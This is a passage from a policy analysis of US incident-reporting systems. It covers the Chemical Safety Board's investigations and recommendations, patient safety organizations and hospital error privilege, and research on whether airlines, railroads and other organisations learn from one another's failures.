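Campaign groups sued in 2017, and in February 2019 a federal court gave the board 12 months to issue a rule. The rule took effect in March 2020. It defines a serious injury as one that leads to death or hospital admission, and substantial property damage as at least $1 million. A company's first report gives the basic facts it knows, such as the chemical involved and the number of people hurt.

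Paula Dinerstein of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, one of the groups that sued, wrote in *Weak Industrial Accident Emissions Rule Final But Not Effective* that the rule "does almost nothing to advance the cause of chemical safety". A report filed within eight hours will rarely explain why an accident happened, but the rule has given the public its first running count of serious accidents. By September 2025 companies had reported more than 555 incidents in 43 states, about 100 a year. The board began posting the data online in July 2022.

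### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped liquid into a tower about 170 feet tall without draining it properly. A faulty gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the real level was about 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into a drum and shot out of the top of its vent stack, which was open to the air. The vapour spread along the ground, and an idling truck's engine probably ignited it. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

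The board's investigators found eight earlier serious incidents involving the same drum between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, the drum had released flammable vapour at or near ground level. By luck, none of those clouds ignited. The refinery had not replaced the drum with a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely.

The board made its first recommendations before it knew the full cause. In August 2005 it urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at all five of its American refineries. The panel, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, reported in January 2007 that all five, not just Texas City, had serious weaknesses in how they managed the risk of fires and explosions.

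Other companies put trailers near dangerous equipment, so in October 2005 the board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, to write new guidance on where to put them. The institute published it in June 2007. In its final report, in March 2007, the board asked the institute and the United Steelworkers union to develop standards on worker fatigue and on measurements that warn of a coming accident. The union left both committees working on the standards in 2009, complaining that industry dominated them, and the institute issued the standards without it in 2010.

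The board also criticised OSHA in its final report. Between 1995 and the explosion, OSHA had carried out only nine planned inspections of its most thorough kind at plants handling dangerous chemicals, none of them at a refinery. The board recommended a national programme of refinery inspections, with particular attention to drums that vented flammable material into the air.

In June 2007, less than three months after the Chemical Safety Board published its report on the BP Texas City refinery explosion, OSHA launched a national inspection program for refineries, which ran until 2011. Inspectors used two lists of questions to check whether staff followed the refinery's written safety procedures. OSHA published one list and kept the other secret so that refineries could not prepare only for the questions they expected.

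The programme used one company's accident as a reason to inspect its competitors. By June 2010, information about Texas City had been public for five years, but Jordan Barab, then one of OSHA's most senior officials, told a Senate committee that inspectors kept finding the same violations at different refineries, including refineries with the same owner, and sometimes in different units of one refinery. Barab concluded that companies were not passing on essential safety lessons, even internally.

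Inspectors also missed some hazards. Washington State, which ran its own version of the programme, cited Tesoro's Anacortes refinery for 17 serious violations in 2009, but its inspectors did not detect that high-temperature hydrogen had weakened the steel in a heat exchanger. The exchanger burst in April 2010, killing seven workers.

The rule against using the board's findings as evidence in lawsuits seems to have mattered little to people who sued BP. Eva Rowe, whose parents both died in the explosion, obtained internal company documents through her lawsuit. She settled in November 2006, four months before the board's final report, and the terms let her make documents public.

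### The dust standard that OSHA did not write

Fine particles of sugar, flour, plastic, wood or metal can explode if they hang in the air near a flame or spark. In 2003 three dust explosions at American factories killed 14 workers. The board looked for similar cases. In November 2006 it published a study of 281 dust fires and explosions that killed 119 people between 1980 and 2005. It recommended that OSHA write a national standard for controlling combustible dust.

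OSHA began a programme of dust inspections in October 2007 instead of issuing a dust standard. The following February, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. OSHA announced in 2009 that it was considering a standard and asked for comments, but it never proposed one. The board declared OSHA's response unacceptable in 2013. OSHA dropped the project in 2017, citing limited resources and other priorities. That May, an explosion at a corn mill in Wisconsin killed five more workers, and the board recommended a standard again in its 2023 report on the mill.

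Opponents argued that dusts vary too much for one rule, that small firms would bear heavy costs, and that OSHA could already cite dangerous workplaces under its general powers. OSHA does have those powers, but they mostly help after an inspector arrives, while a standard sets out in advance what every factory must do. Even when OSHA wants to issue a safety or health standard, it is slow to do so, taking more than seven years on average according to a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

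### How many recommendations succeed

By the end of September 2025 the board had issued 1,025 recommendations and closed 902 of them, or 88 per cent. PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, notes that the board closes some recommendations as superseded, and others as "Unacceptable Action" when it has given up on a recipient. The board's annual report does not separate these from the successes, so recipients fully adopted at most 88 per cent. A repair at one plant also counts the same as a new national standard.

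The annual report gives no average time to adoption. Individual recommendations have taken anything from months to decades:

| Recommendation | Recipient | Issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect refineries nationally | OSHA | March 2007 | Programme began after less than 3 months |
| Write guidance on placing trailers | American Petroleum Institute | October 2005 | Guidance after 20 months |
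| Develop measures that warn of accidents | American Petroleum Institute and United Steelworkers | March 2007 | Institute's standard after 37 months, without the union |
| Write a combustible dust standard | OSHA | November 2006 | OSHA abandoned the project in 2017 |

These cases are prominent and may not be typical, but they suggest that OSHA found it much easier to inspect under existing rules than to write a new one. A more recent example also suggests this. The board wants plants to install valves that workers can close from a safe distance to cut off the fuel to a fire. It linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to EPA and OSHA were still open after more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

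### Delays and poor management

The board has often been slow and badly run. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the board, criticised it for taking too long over investigations. In a 2014 report, a House committee accused the board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, of mismanagement and of retaliating against staff, and he resigned in 2015. A backlog then built up, with some cases dating from 2016, and plants could wait years to learn why another had exploded.

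The board cleared the backlog in December 2023 and completed 22 investigation reports in the three years to September 2025. Its empty seats are now a more urgent problem. AIHA (2026), an association for workplace health specialists, quotes the inspector general's warning that a board with one member could not approve investigation reports or safety recommendations. The terms of both remaining members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, end in February 2027, and the statute has no provision for members to stay on until they are replaced.

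### The attempt to close the board

President Trump has tried to abolish the board in every budget of both his terms. *Trump revives efforts to kill Chemical Safety Board* (Borst, 2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 proposal, published in May 2025, would have "permanently cancelled" it by the end of September 2026. The administration argued, much as Clinton's had, that the board duplicated the work of EPA and OSHA.

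Those agencies investigate chemical accidents too, but mainly to decide whether a company broke their rules. They have less reason to ask whether the rules were good enough, as the board did after Texas City. Some of the companies the board investigates evidently find it useful. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

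Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board and funded it at $14 million. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the House had started at $8.2 million and the Senate at $14.4 million. The bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, and became law on 23 January 2026.

The White House again requested no funding for the board for fiscal 2027. It told Oregon Public Broadcasting that the board was also unconstitutional, because its independence interfered with the President's control of the executive branch. Sherwood (2026) reported this reply in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, days after the Longview tank burst, and noted that Republicans in Congress had separately proposed cutting the board's budget by more than 40 per cent.

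As of early December 2026 the board is still operating. In November it released a video about remotely operated shut-off valves. A stopgap law continues current federal spending only until 11 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

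## Patient safety organizations since 1999

Medical errors kill far more Americans than chemical accidents do, but usually one patient at a time, and no federal board investigates them. In 2005 Congress instead created a legal privilege for accounts of errors that hospitals share with outside expert groups called patient safety organizations. Most hospitals that use these organizations value them, but few of the organizations contribute to the national database meant to combine their reports.

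### Why hospitals kept errors to themselves

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the American government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report cited studies suggesting that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and argued that most errors came from faulty systems, not reckless individuals. If a ward keeps two drugs in nearly identical vials, a tired nurse will eventually pick up the wrong one, and if the hospital fires her, the vials will still be easy to confuse. Another hospital with the same vials could separate them before anyone got hurt, but only if it heard about the first hospital's mistake.

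Hospitals had good reasons not to tell each other about their errors. An injured patient can sue for malpractice, and the patient's lawyer can use a candid written account of what went wrong. Many states had "peer review" laws that protected doctors' reviews of each other's work, but some states had none, and the laws typically covered only hospitals. A hospital usually lost the protection if it sent the material elsewhere, so discussing its errors with another hospital carried a legal risk.

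The institute called for a national system of reporting and learning. Congress responded by passing the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, unanimously in the Senate and by 428 votes to 3 in the House. President George W. Bush signed it in July 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services did not issue the detailed rules until 2008, and the first patient safety organizations began work that year.

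### How the 2005 Act works

A patient safety organization is a company, non-profit or public body that hospitals and other healthcare providers hire to help them learn from errors. Health insurers, regulators and accreditors cannot run one, presumably because they could use what they learned against providers. The organization certifies to AHRQ, the federal research agency for healthcare quality, that it has qualified staff, can analyse errors and can keep material confidential. AHRQ then lists the organization publicly. It must renew its certification every three years and hold contracts with at least two providers in every two-year period.

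The government does not pay these organizations for this work. They vary widely in size, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the HHS inspector general. AHRQ listed 108 of them in 2023. Among the 44 that told AHRQ they worked with hospitals, the smallest served one hospital, the largest served 946, and the median was 47.

A hospital joins a patient safety organization voluntarily and decides what to send it. The hospital collects the material in a "patient safety evaluation system", which may be a restricted part of its incident-reporting software. Under the 2008 rules, protection begins when the hospital puts material into this system for the organization and records the date. The protection ends if the hospital removes the material for another use before sending it.

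The Act protects "patient safety work product", which is mainly reports, data and analysis that a provider develops to send to a patient safety organization, and the organization's own analysis. It excludes medical records, bills, discharge information and anything else that exists separately from the evaluation system. A hospital therefore cannot make a patient's chart secret by sending a copy to its patient safety organization.

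The Act gives this material two kinds of protection. Under the privilege, nobody can subpoena it or demand it in discovery, whether in a lawsuit, a prosecution or a disciplinary case against a doctor, except in a few narrow situations. Journalists cannot get it through a freedom of information request either. The confidentiality rule binds the people who already hold the material, including the hospital, and forbids them to pass it on. The main exceptions allow these disclosures:

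- The hospital and its patient safety organization can exchange the material, and can share it with other providers and organizations after removing names and other direct identifiers.
- Anyone can receive it if every provider it identifies agrees in writing.
- The Food and Drug Administration can receive material about a product it regulates, and researchers can receive it for projects that HHS has approved.
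- The police can receive it if the person disclosing it reasonably believes that it concerns a crime and that the police need it.
- A criminal court can use it if a judge first examines it in private and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.
- An employee who claims that an employer punished them for reporting can use it in their own case, under a court order that keeps it confidential.

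Someone who knowingly or recklessly leaks the material faces a civil penalty, which the Act set at up to $10,000 for each violation. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces this rule.

The Act gives no immunity for the error itself. A hospital that reports a fatal overdose can still lose a malpractice case over it, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA in time may avoid a penalty from the FAA.

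### One medication error, document by document

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to deliver a blood thinner at ten times the prescribed rate. The patient bleeds badly and spends an extra week in hospital. The error leaves a trail of documents, and the Act protects only some of them:

| Document | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chart entries on the dose and the bleeding | No | Part of the medical record |
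| The pump's log and the pharmacy's dispensing record | No | Original records that exist anyway |
| The bill for the extra week | No | Billing information |
| The nurse's report, written for the patient safety organization | Yes | Developed for the organization and sent to it |
| A report that state law requires | No, according to HHS | Written for another purpose |
| The hospital's analysis of the causes, done for the organization | Yes | Developed for the organization and sent to it |
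| The organization's advice to the hospital | Yes | Developed by the organization |

If the patient sues, his lawyer can obtain the chart and the pump's log, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert, who will quickly find the tenfold error. But suppose the nurse wrote in her report that the decimal point on the pump's screen is hard to see, and that two colleagues had made the same slip the month before. The lawyer cannot demand that report. He could still learn about the screen and the earlier slips by questioning the staff, but only if he thought to ask about them.

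The patient safety organization may notice that three other hospitals have reported similar errors with the same pump. It can then warn all its members without naming the hospitals, and a hospital that has never noticed the problem can check its own pumps and their logs.

One hospital told the inspector general's staff that its patient safety organization had alerted members to a malfunction in a medical device. The hospital then identified the device on its own premises and fixed the problem, according to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019).

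### Court fights over records that states require

Many states require hospitals to record or report serious errors. Hospital staff would prefer to write one report for both the state and their patient safety organization, but it was unclear whether the privilege would cover it.

In 2012, an Illinois appeals court held that the Act protected a pharmacy's incident reports. Two state supreme courts then denied hospitals similar protection. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital asked for a nurse's report on the event, which the hospital had kept in its evaluation system. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the Act does not protect reports that hospitals create to comply with state law.

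The Florida case was *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*. Florida's voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". A family suing over a woman's severe neurological injury asked for such records, and the hospital argued that the federal Act protected some of them and overrode the amendment. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court rejected that argument for records that state law required the hospital to keep. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

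Kentucky's court clarified its position in another case in 2016, ruling that documents are privileged if a hospital develops them only to report to its patient safety organization, but that storing information in the evaluation system does not excuse the hospital from its other reporting duties. HHS issued similar guidance that year, stating that information a hospital prepares for any purpose other than reporting to a patient safety organization is not work product.

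Patients' lawyers argue that without this distinction, a hospital could hide a record that state lawmakers wanted patients or regulators to see by filing it elsewhere. Theirs seems the better reading of the Act, which does not protect records that exist separately. Hospitals object on practical grounds that a nurse who has just witnessed an error does not know which law will apply to the form she is filling out. The hospital may need two accounts of the same event, and a nurse who expects a court to read one of them may be guarded in both.

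The rulings seem to have made hospitals more cautious. One patient safety organization told the inspector general's staff that some Florida hospitals did not report safety information because they were unsure of the protections. In the 2019 survey, 57 per cent of participating hospitals said it was hard to determine what counted as work product. Hospitals were still uncertain in 2025, when they told HHS OIG that state inspectors had sometimes asked to see material the hospitals believed was confidential.

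Others worry that the privilege protects too much. Experts at one patient advocacy group told the inspector general's staff that hospitals may report an error to a patient safety organization just to keep the details from the family. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. The Act gives patients and families no role in the programme, and most of the five organizations the staff interviewed did not accept reports from patients.

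### What hospitals say they gain

For the 2019 report, the inspector general surveyed a random sample of American general hospitals in mid-2018, and 474 of 598 replied. About 59 per cent worked with a patient safety organization. Of these, 97 per cent found the relationship valuable, and half found it very valuable. The legal protections were a very important reason for joining for 83 per cent.

The hospitals' answers about results varied more. Eighty per cent of participating hospitals said feedback from their organization had helped prevent later events, and 63 per cent said it had measurably improved safety. The inspector general did not check these self-reported benefits, and a hospital that found the service useless would probably have left. The later review notes that studies support some specific methods these organizations use, but that little research has examined whether the programme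 as a whole has made American patients safer.

Hospitals and patient safety organizations particularly liked "safe tables", which are confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss errors and possible remedies. One organization said that its membership had quadrupled since it began offering them, and that providers who hesitate to submit written reports "will talk in a protected environment". Written reports are easier to search and count, but a conversation lets an engineer or pharmacist from another hospital ask whether their own hospital's equipment has the same fault.

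Among hospitals that did not join the programme, 97 per cent said it duplicated other safety efforts, 87 per cent mentioned the workload, and nearly three-quarters cited uncertainty about the legal protections as a factor. Hospitals already report to state agencies, Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people) and accreditors, often in different formats. One organization told HHS OIG that the data its hospitals send Medicare on patients' falls are of little use for preventing falls, so the hospitals have to collect a second set.

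### Errors that nobody records

Hospitals cannot share errors they do not notice. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* compared hospitals' incident reports with harm that an earlier study had found among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. It found that the reporting systems had captured about 14 per cent of the harm events.

Fear does not seem to explain most of the gap. Hospital administrators said that staff had not considered 61 per cent of all the harm events reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. A privilege might persuade a frightened nurse to report a mistake, but it does not help when staff see a bad drug reaction as a normal part of treatment.

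The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of the events, compared with 86 per cent in the earlier study. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer one also counts events that hospitals caught through other surveillance systems.

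HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and that even fewer led to improvements. Patient safety organizations began work between 2008 and 2018, yet the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only from about 27 per cent to 25 per cent over that decade. This doesn't prove that the organizations failed, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without them, but it is hard to see a large national effect.

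### The slow start of the national database

A patient safety organization receives error reports only from its own members. The Act therefore called for a Network of Patient Safety Databases, which would pool de-identified reports so that AHRQ and researchers could look for national patterns. A rare fault that appears once in each of 20 organizations' records might be noticed only in the pooled data.

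In 2010 AHRQ expected the network to be ready for data by February 2011. A contractor that removes identifying details from reports was ready in 2012, and some organizations began to submit them. Five years later the contractor had not released any data to the network, because removing the details also removed much of what made the reports useful. AHRQ opened the network's public website in June 2019, almost 14 years after the Act.

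The reports also had to use AHRQ's standard forms, the Common Formats, so that an event such as a fall would be defined the same way everywhere. In the 2019 survey, 31 of 74 patient safety organizations neither accepted reports in these formats nor converted reports to them. The forms also fit some errors badly, which made them much less useful for standardizing reports. One hospital put up to half of its events in the "other" category, and one organization said that as many as 80 per cent of its events were in that category.

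By 2019 the network held 1.8 million records, but three organizations had supplied 87 per cent of them. Participation has stayed low, with between 3 and 13 organizations contributing each year from 2010 to 2022. The network received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one organization told HHS OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year. ECRI's *Improving Patient Safety Nationwide Through PSOs* advertises more than 8 million reports in the collection of another large organization, run by two non-profits.

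AHRQ cannot require anyone to contribute, and contributing costs money. In return, organizations mostly get broad statistics on types of events, which seldom help a hospital decide what to change. Some hospitals also fear that HHS will punish them for what they reveal, since it also pays them for treating Medicare patients. The contractor removes each hospital's identity before HHS sees a report, but evidently not all hospitals trust this arrangement.

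The inspector general has suggested leaving the records where they are. AHRQ would send the same query to every organization, each would run it on its own records, and AHRQ would combine only the results. This would amount to a retrospective review at many hospitals at once, without any of them handing over a report. It would still miss errors that staff never recorded.

### Mandatory reporting in Pennsylvania

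Pennsylvania had taken a different approach three years before the federal Act. A 2002 state law created the Patient Safety Authority, an independent agency that collects and analyses reports of errors, and required healthcare facilities to report to it. Hospitals, surgical centres, birthing centres and abortion clinics began reporting in June 2004.

Pennsylvania hospitals must report both "serious events", which harmed a patient, and "incidents", which could have harmed a patient but did not. Most other systems call the latter near misses, and no other state has required hospitals to report both. Hospitals report serious events to the Patient Safety Authority and to the state's Department of Health, which licenses them, and must tell the patient in writing within seven days. They report near misses only to the Authority, whose job is to learn from them.

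Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics had filed more than 3 million reports by the end of 2017, or about 220,000 a year. That is more than the national network received from the whole country in 2022, although Pennsylvania has about 4 per cent of the American population. The Authority uses the reports to write a quarterly advisory on errors that are frequent, severe or new, and sends specialists to help individual hospitals.

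A legal duty produces more reports than an invitation, but it does not guarantee complete reporting. Pennsylvania's nurses and doctors still have to recognise an error before they can report it. Hospitals elsewhere have narrower duties, and in the 2025 memo *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the HHS inspector general raised concerns that hospitals were not consistently following Medicare's and the states' reporting requirements. A high count also does not show that care in Pennsylvania is safer or more dangerous than elsewhere, for the same reason that pilots' mistakes cannot be counted from their reports.

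### Cuts at the federal agency since 2025

The Trump administration has sharply reduced AHRQ. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* reports that AHRQ's workforce fell from 298 in fiscal 2024 to 103 in December 2025. AJMC's *AHRQ Grant Freeze Halts Patient Safety Research Nationwide* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 74 by July 2026.

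Research has suffered most visibly. Congress gave AHRQ $345 million for fiscal 2026, but *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026) reported that the agency had spent less than $15 million of it on grants by late July. That month, AHRQ also told researchers it was halting at least 104 existing grants, many for work on patient safety. It had still issued no new grants by mid-October, according to *Reimagining the Future of Health Research After Sweeping Cuts* (Hanson and Gorenstein, 2026). A medical society has sued, arguing that the government must spend the money Congress provided.

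HHS says AHRQ is returning to its core mission and will award grants again. But Roll Call's *Nobody answers* (2026) reported that HHS proposed cutting a third of AHRQ's funding in its fiscal 2027 budget request, arguing that much of the agency's research was wasteful or duplicated work done elsewhere.

Patient safety organizations are less exposed to these cuts than researchers. Hospitals pay for their services, and the privilege comes from a statute that only Congress can change. The small AHRQ division that oversees them was still working in November 2025, when it revised its annual survey form in *NonSubstantive Change Request* (2025), partly on the inspector general's advice. In March 2026 the inspector general accepted that AHRQ had carried out two of the four recommendations in *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, on involving patients and explaining how the national network protects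 data. The other two, on coordinating the programme with the department's other safety work and using newer technology in the network, remain open.

AHRQ has also kept its list up to date. In January 2026 it removed Vizient's patient safety organization, one of the largest in the country. The organization gave up its listing voluntarily, a few weeks after Sentact (2025), a healthcare technology company, announced that it had bought the organization, so the removal does not appear to be a result of the cuts.

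No published study appears to have measured the effect of the cuts on the programme. The cuts are most likely to damage the parts that depend on AHRQ's staff and money, especially the national network, which was already weak. Organizations also rely on the agency for advice, and in 2017 it answered 1,134 requests for help. The harm would be more serious if the agency had too few staff to renew listings, which expire after three years. A hospital whose patient safety organization drops off the list can no longer send it new reports under the privilege.

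## How the older systems compare, and whether firms learn from each other's failures

This table compares the patient safety organizations with the aviation, nuclear and chemical systems. Nuclear power has two rows because INPO reviews plants privately, while the NRC requires them to answer publicly.

| System | Who receives the account | Who can read it | What the law protects | Why anyone takes part | Must others respond? |
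|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: NASA's reporting system | NASA | Anyone, but only a de-identified selection | The FAA cannot use most reports against the reporter, and waives some penalties | The waiver, and trust in NASA's confidentiality | No |
| Nuclear: INPO | INPO, the industry's own body | Member companies, and NRC staff at the plants | The NRC may keep secret what INPO gives it voluntarily | Fear that one plant's accident will hurt all; insurance premiums | Yes, under peer pressure: INPO checks how each plant responded |
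| Nuclear: NRC bulletins | The NRC | Anyone | No special protection | Legal duty | Yes, in writing and by a deadline |
| Chemicals: Chemical Safety Board | The board | Anyone | Nobody can use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages | Legal duty, backed by subpoenas | EPA and the Department of Labor must reply; companies need not |
| Medicine: patient safety organizations | An organization the hospital hires | The hospital and its organization; others mostly after names come out | Privilege for accounts written for the organization | The privilege, and useful advice | No |

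Confidentiality seems to bring in more reports. The best evidence is from aviation, where the FAA's own programme reportedly received no reports and NASA's soon received hundreds a month. Pilots presumably made much the same mistakes in 1976, when they could report to NASA, as in 1975, when they could report to the FAA. Today's totals are a poor guide to the effect of confidentiality, because NASA's 10,000 reports a month include misread charts, while the Chemical Safety Board's 100 or so a year all concern serious accidents.

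But outsiders can act only on reports they can read. Any paper mill could read the Chemical Safety Board's update on the Longview tank and check its own tanks. When a hospital reports a confusing infusion pump to its patient safety organization, however, hospitals that belong to other such organizations may never hear of it, and the national database has done little to spread these lessons.

Separate channels for raw reports and published lessons ease this conflict, because analysts and other firms need different information. A NASA analyst may need to call the pilot to ask what the controller said, while another airline only needs to know that the chart's side view leaves out a minimum altitude. NASA can therefore keep the pilot's name from the FAA and still get the chart fixed. INPO does something similar within its industry, as does Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority for near misses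 in the state's hospitals.

This works only if the people who receive the reports notice which ones matter. Outsiders cannot check their judgement, because they never see the reports that led to no warning.

### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

A firm that finds a fault in its own work can disclose it or hope that nobody else finds out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the fault, and that the firm would then lose 100 in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Silence costs the firm 20 on average (0.2 × 100). Disclosure costs 30, because the firm would certainly face some legal bills and bad publicity. Even if a warning would be worth 200 to other firms, the firm that discloses receives none of that benefit, so it saves 10 on average by staying silent.

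Each of three policies could change the firm's choice:

| Policy | Cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | Silence |
| Immunity removes half the cost of disclosure | 20 | 15 | Disclosure |
| The chance of discovery rises to 40 per cent | 40 | 30 | Disclosure |
| A duty to report adds a fine of 100 for concealment | 40 | 30 | Disclosure |

Immunity makes a difference here only if it removes more than 10 of the 30. If most of the 30 comes from lawsuits and lost customers, a regulator's promise not to fine the firm may not remove that much.

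Raising the chance of discovery works once that chance passes 30 per cent. Something like this may have happened in aviation. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), a study of American airlines, notes that airline incidents were inconsistently reported until the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984, after which reported incidents rose substantially. Some of that rise may be incidents that the computers detected automatically.

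How well a duty to report works also depends on the chance of discovery. With the extra fine, a firm that conceals the fault risks losing 200 instead of 100, so a 20 per cent chance of discovery gives an expected loss of 40. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 10, and the firm would still say nothing. FirstEnergy had a legal duty to answer the NRC's questions about Davis-Besse truthfully, but it misled the agency.

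A confidential channel is a fourth option. Suppose a report to a trusted third party costs the firm only 10, and the lesson the third party publishes is worth 120 to other firms instead of the full 200. The firm will report, since 10 is less than 20. Other firms lose some detail but do far better than if the firm kept quiet.

The example has so far assumed that the firm knows about the fault, but in a retrospective review the firm must first decide whether to look for one. Suppose the law requires firms to report only the faults they know about. A firm that looks and finds a fault then loses 30 by disclosing it, while a firm that never looks still risks only 20, so the duty gives firms a reason not to look. Under immunity, a firm that finds a fault loses 15 and one that never looks still risks 20, so the firm has a reason to look if the search costs little. The example leaves out what firms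 gain by fixing a fault before it does more damage. The NRC avoids the problem by requiring operators to look.

Employees face a similar choice inside the firm. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a 2018 research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, reports that hospital staff who keep quiet about an error often do so because they don't trust managers to look for its true causes. Their distrust has some basis. The review cites the sociologist Charles Perrow on industrial accidents. Operators' errors had been blamed for 70 to 80 per cent of them, but a re-examination found that operators had caused only 30 to 40 per cent.

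### Airlines and the experience of others

Even a clear warning helps only if the firms that receive it act on it. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them, according to Haunschild and Sullivan. To find out whether such cases are typical, researchers have compared firms' accident rates over many years.

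Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence, and calculated how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. They tested whether this variety predicted the airline's rate of accidents and incidents in the following year, allowing for its size, age, profits and number of recent events.

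Airlines whose past failures had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. When causes varied across several events, one standard deviation more variety (a common measure of the typical gap between cases) went with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. When causes varied within single events, it went with about 0.9 fewer. Both effects are large, since the average rate was about 4.

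One airline executive gave the researchers a likely explanation. A pilot at the executive's airline took off without de-icing the aircraft, and in the same year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on another aircraft's engines. The accidents looked unrelated, but both involved people hurrying because the airline stressed on-time departures so heavily. If both had involved ice, the airline might have rewritten its de-icing rules without investigating further.

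The study is weaker evidence about learning from other firms. It measured outside experience by the total miles that all airlines had flown, not by other airlines' accidents, though Dahlin and colleagues cite it as showing that airlines learn from each other's accidents. For airlines that flew many types of aircraft, a 10 per cent rise in total miles was associated with about 0.27 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, from an average of 2.82. Airlines with few types of aircraft showed no such gain. Total miles rise every year, as do aircraft quality and the number of safety rules, and Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that their measure probably reflects these changes too.

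### Railroads and the role of investigators

American freight railroads offer a more direct test. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) studied accident costs at the largest railroads from 1975 to 2001. It compared each railroad's accident rate with the rate it could be expected to aim for, given its own past and its competitors' records. Railroads close to that target learned mainly from their own experience, while those far from it benefited less from their own operations and accidents and more from those of other railroads.

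A railroad that is doing about as well as it expects has little reason to study a competitor's derailment. This is worrying for any system that relies on firms to read each other's disclosures, because a firm that believes its safety record is normal may be the least likely to read them.

*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), the newest study of this kind, covers the same industry and years and examines how lessons from accidents spread. A railroad can analyse its own accident, copy another railroad's response, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations or obey a new regulation. Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that the lessons from others reached them through investigators' recommendations and regulation. They conclude that organisations should not be left to deal with their failures alone.

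This is the most useful result for anyone designing a reporting system, but it covers only one heavily regulated industry, and it isn't an independent check on the 2007 study because both cover the same railroads over the same years. The result also depends on regulators who act. A Carrier Management analysis (2026) describes a recurring cycle in American rail safety in which the industry objected, the Federal Railroad Administration failed to act, Congress yielded and another accident followed. In 1980, for example, a train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in Muldraugh, Kentucky, partly because the rail was dangerously worn, and about 6,500 people had to leave their homes. Worn rail is one of several track defects that together still contribute to about a quarter of rail accidents.

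Surgeons also seem to learn from colleagues' failures. Dahlin and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which cardiac surgeons had better results after other surgeons' operations failed. They suggest that surgeons see more to learn from these failures because they blame them on what the other surgeon did, while they blame their own on bad luck. The same habit could make firms less likely to learn from each other, if a firm decides that a competitor was careless and that its own staff would never make the same mistake.

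### Rocket launches and near misses

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how organisations learn from failed and successful rocket launches, using data on more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held for three years, about 70 per cent of the knowledge from a failure would remain, compared with about 4 per cent from a success.

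These figures describe what organisations learned from their own launches, so they don't show that one launch company learns from another's explosion. They suggest that people treat a near miss as a success. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely, and NASA investigated only briefly. The same kind of event destroyed Columbia early the next year and killed its crew of seven. A commission then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

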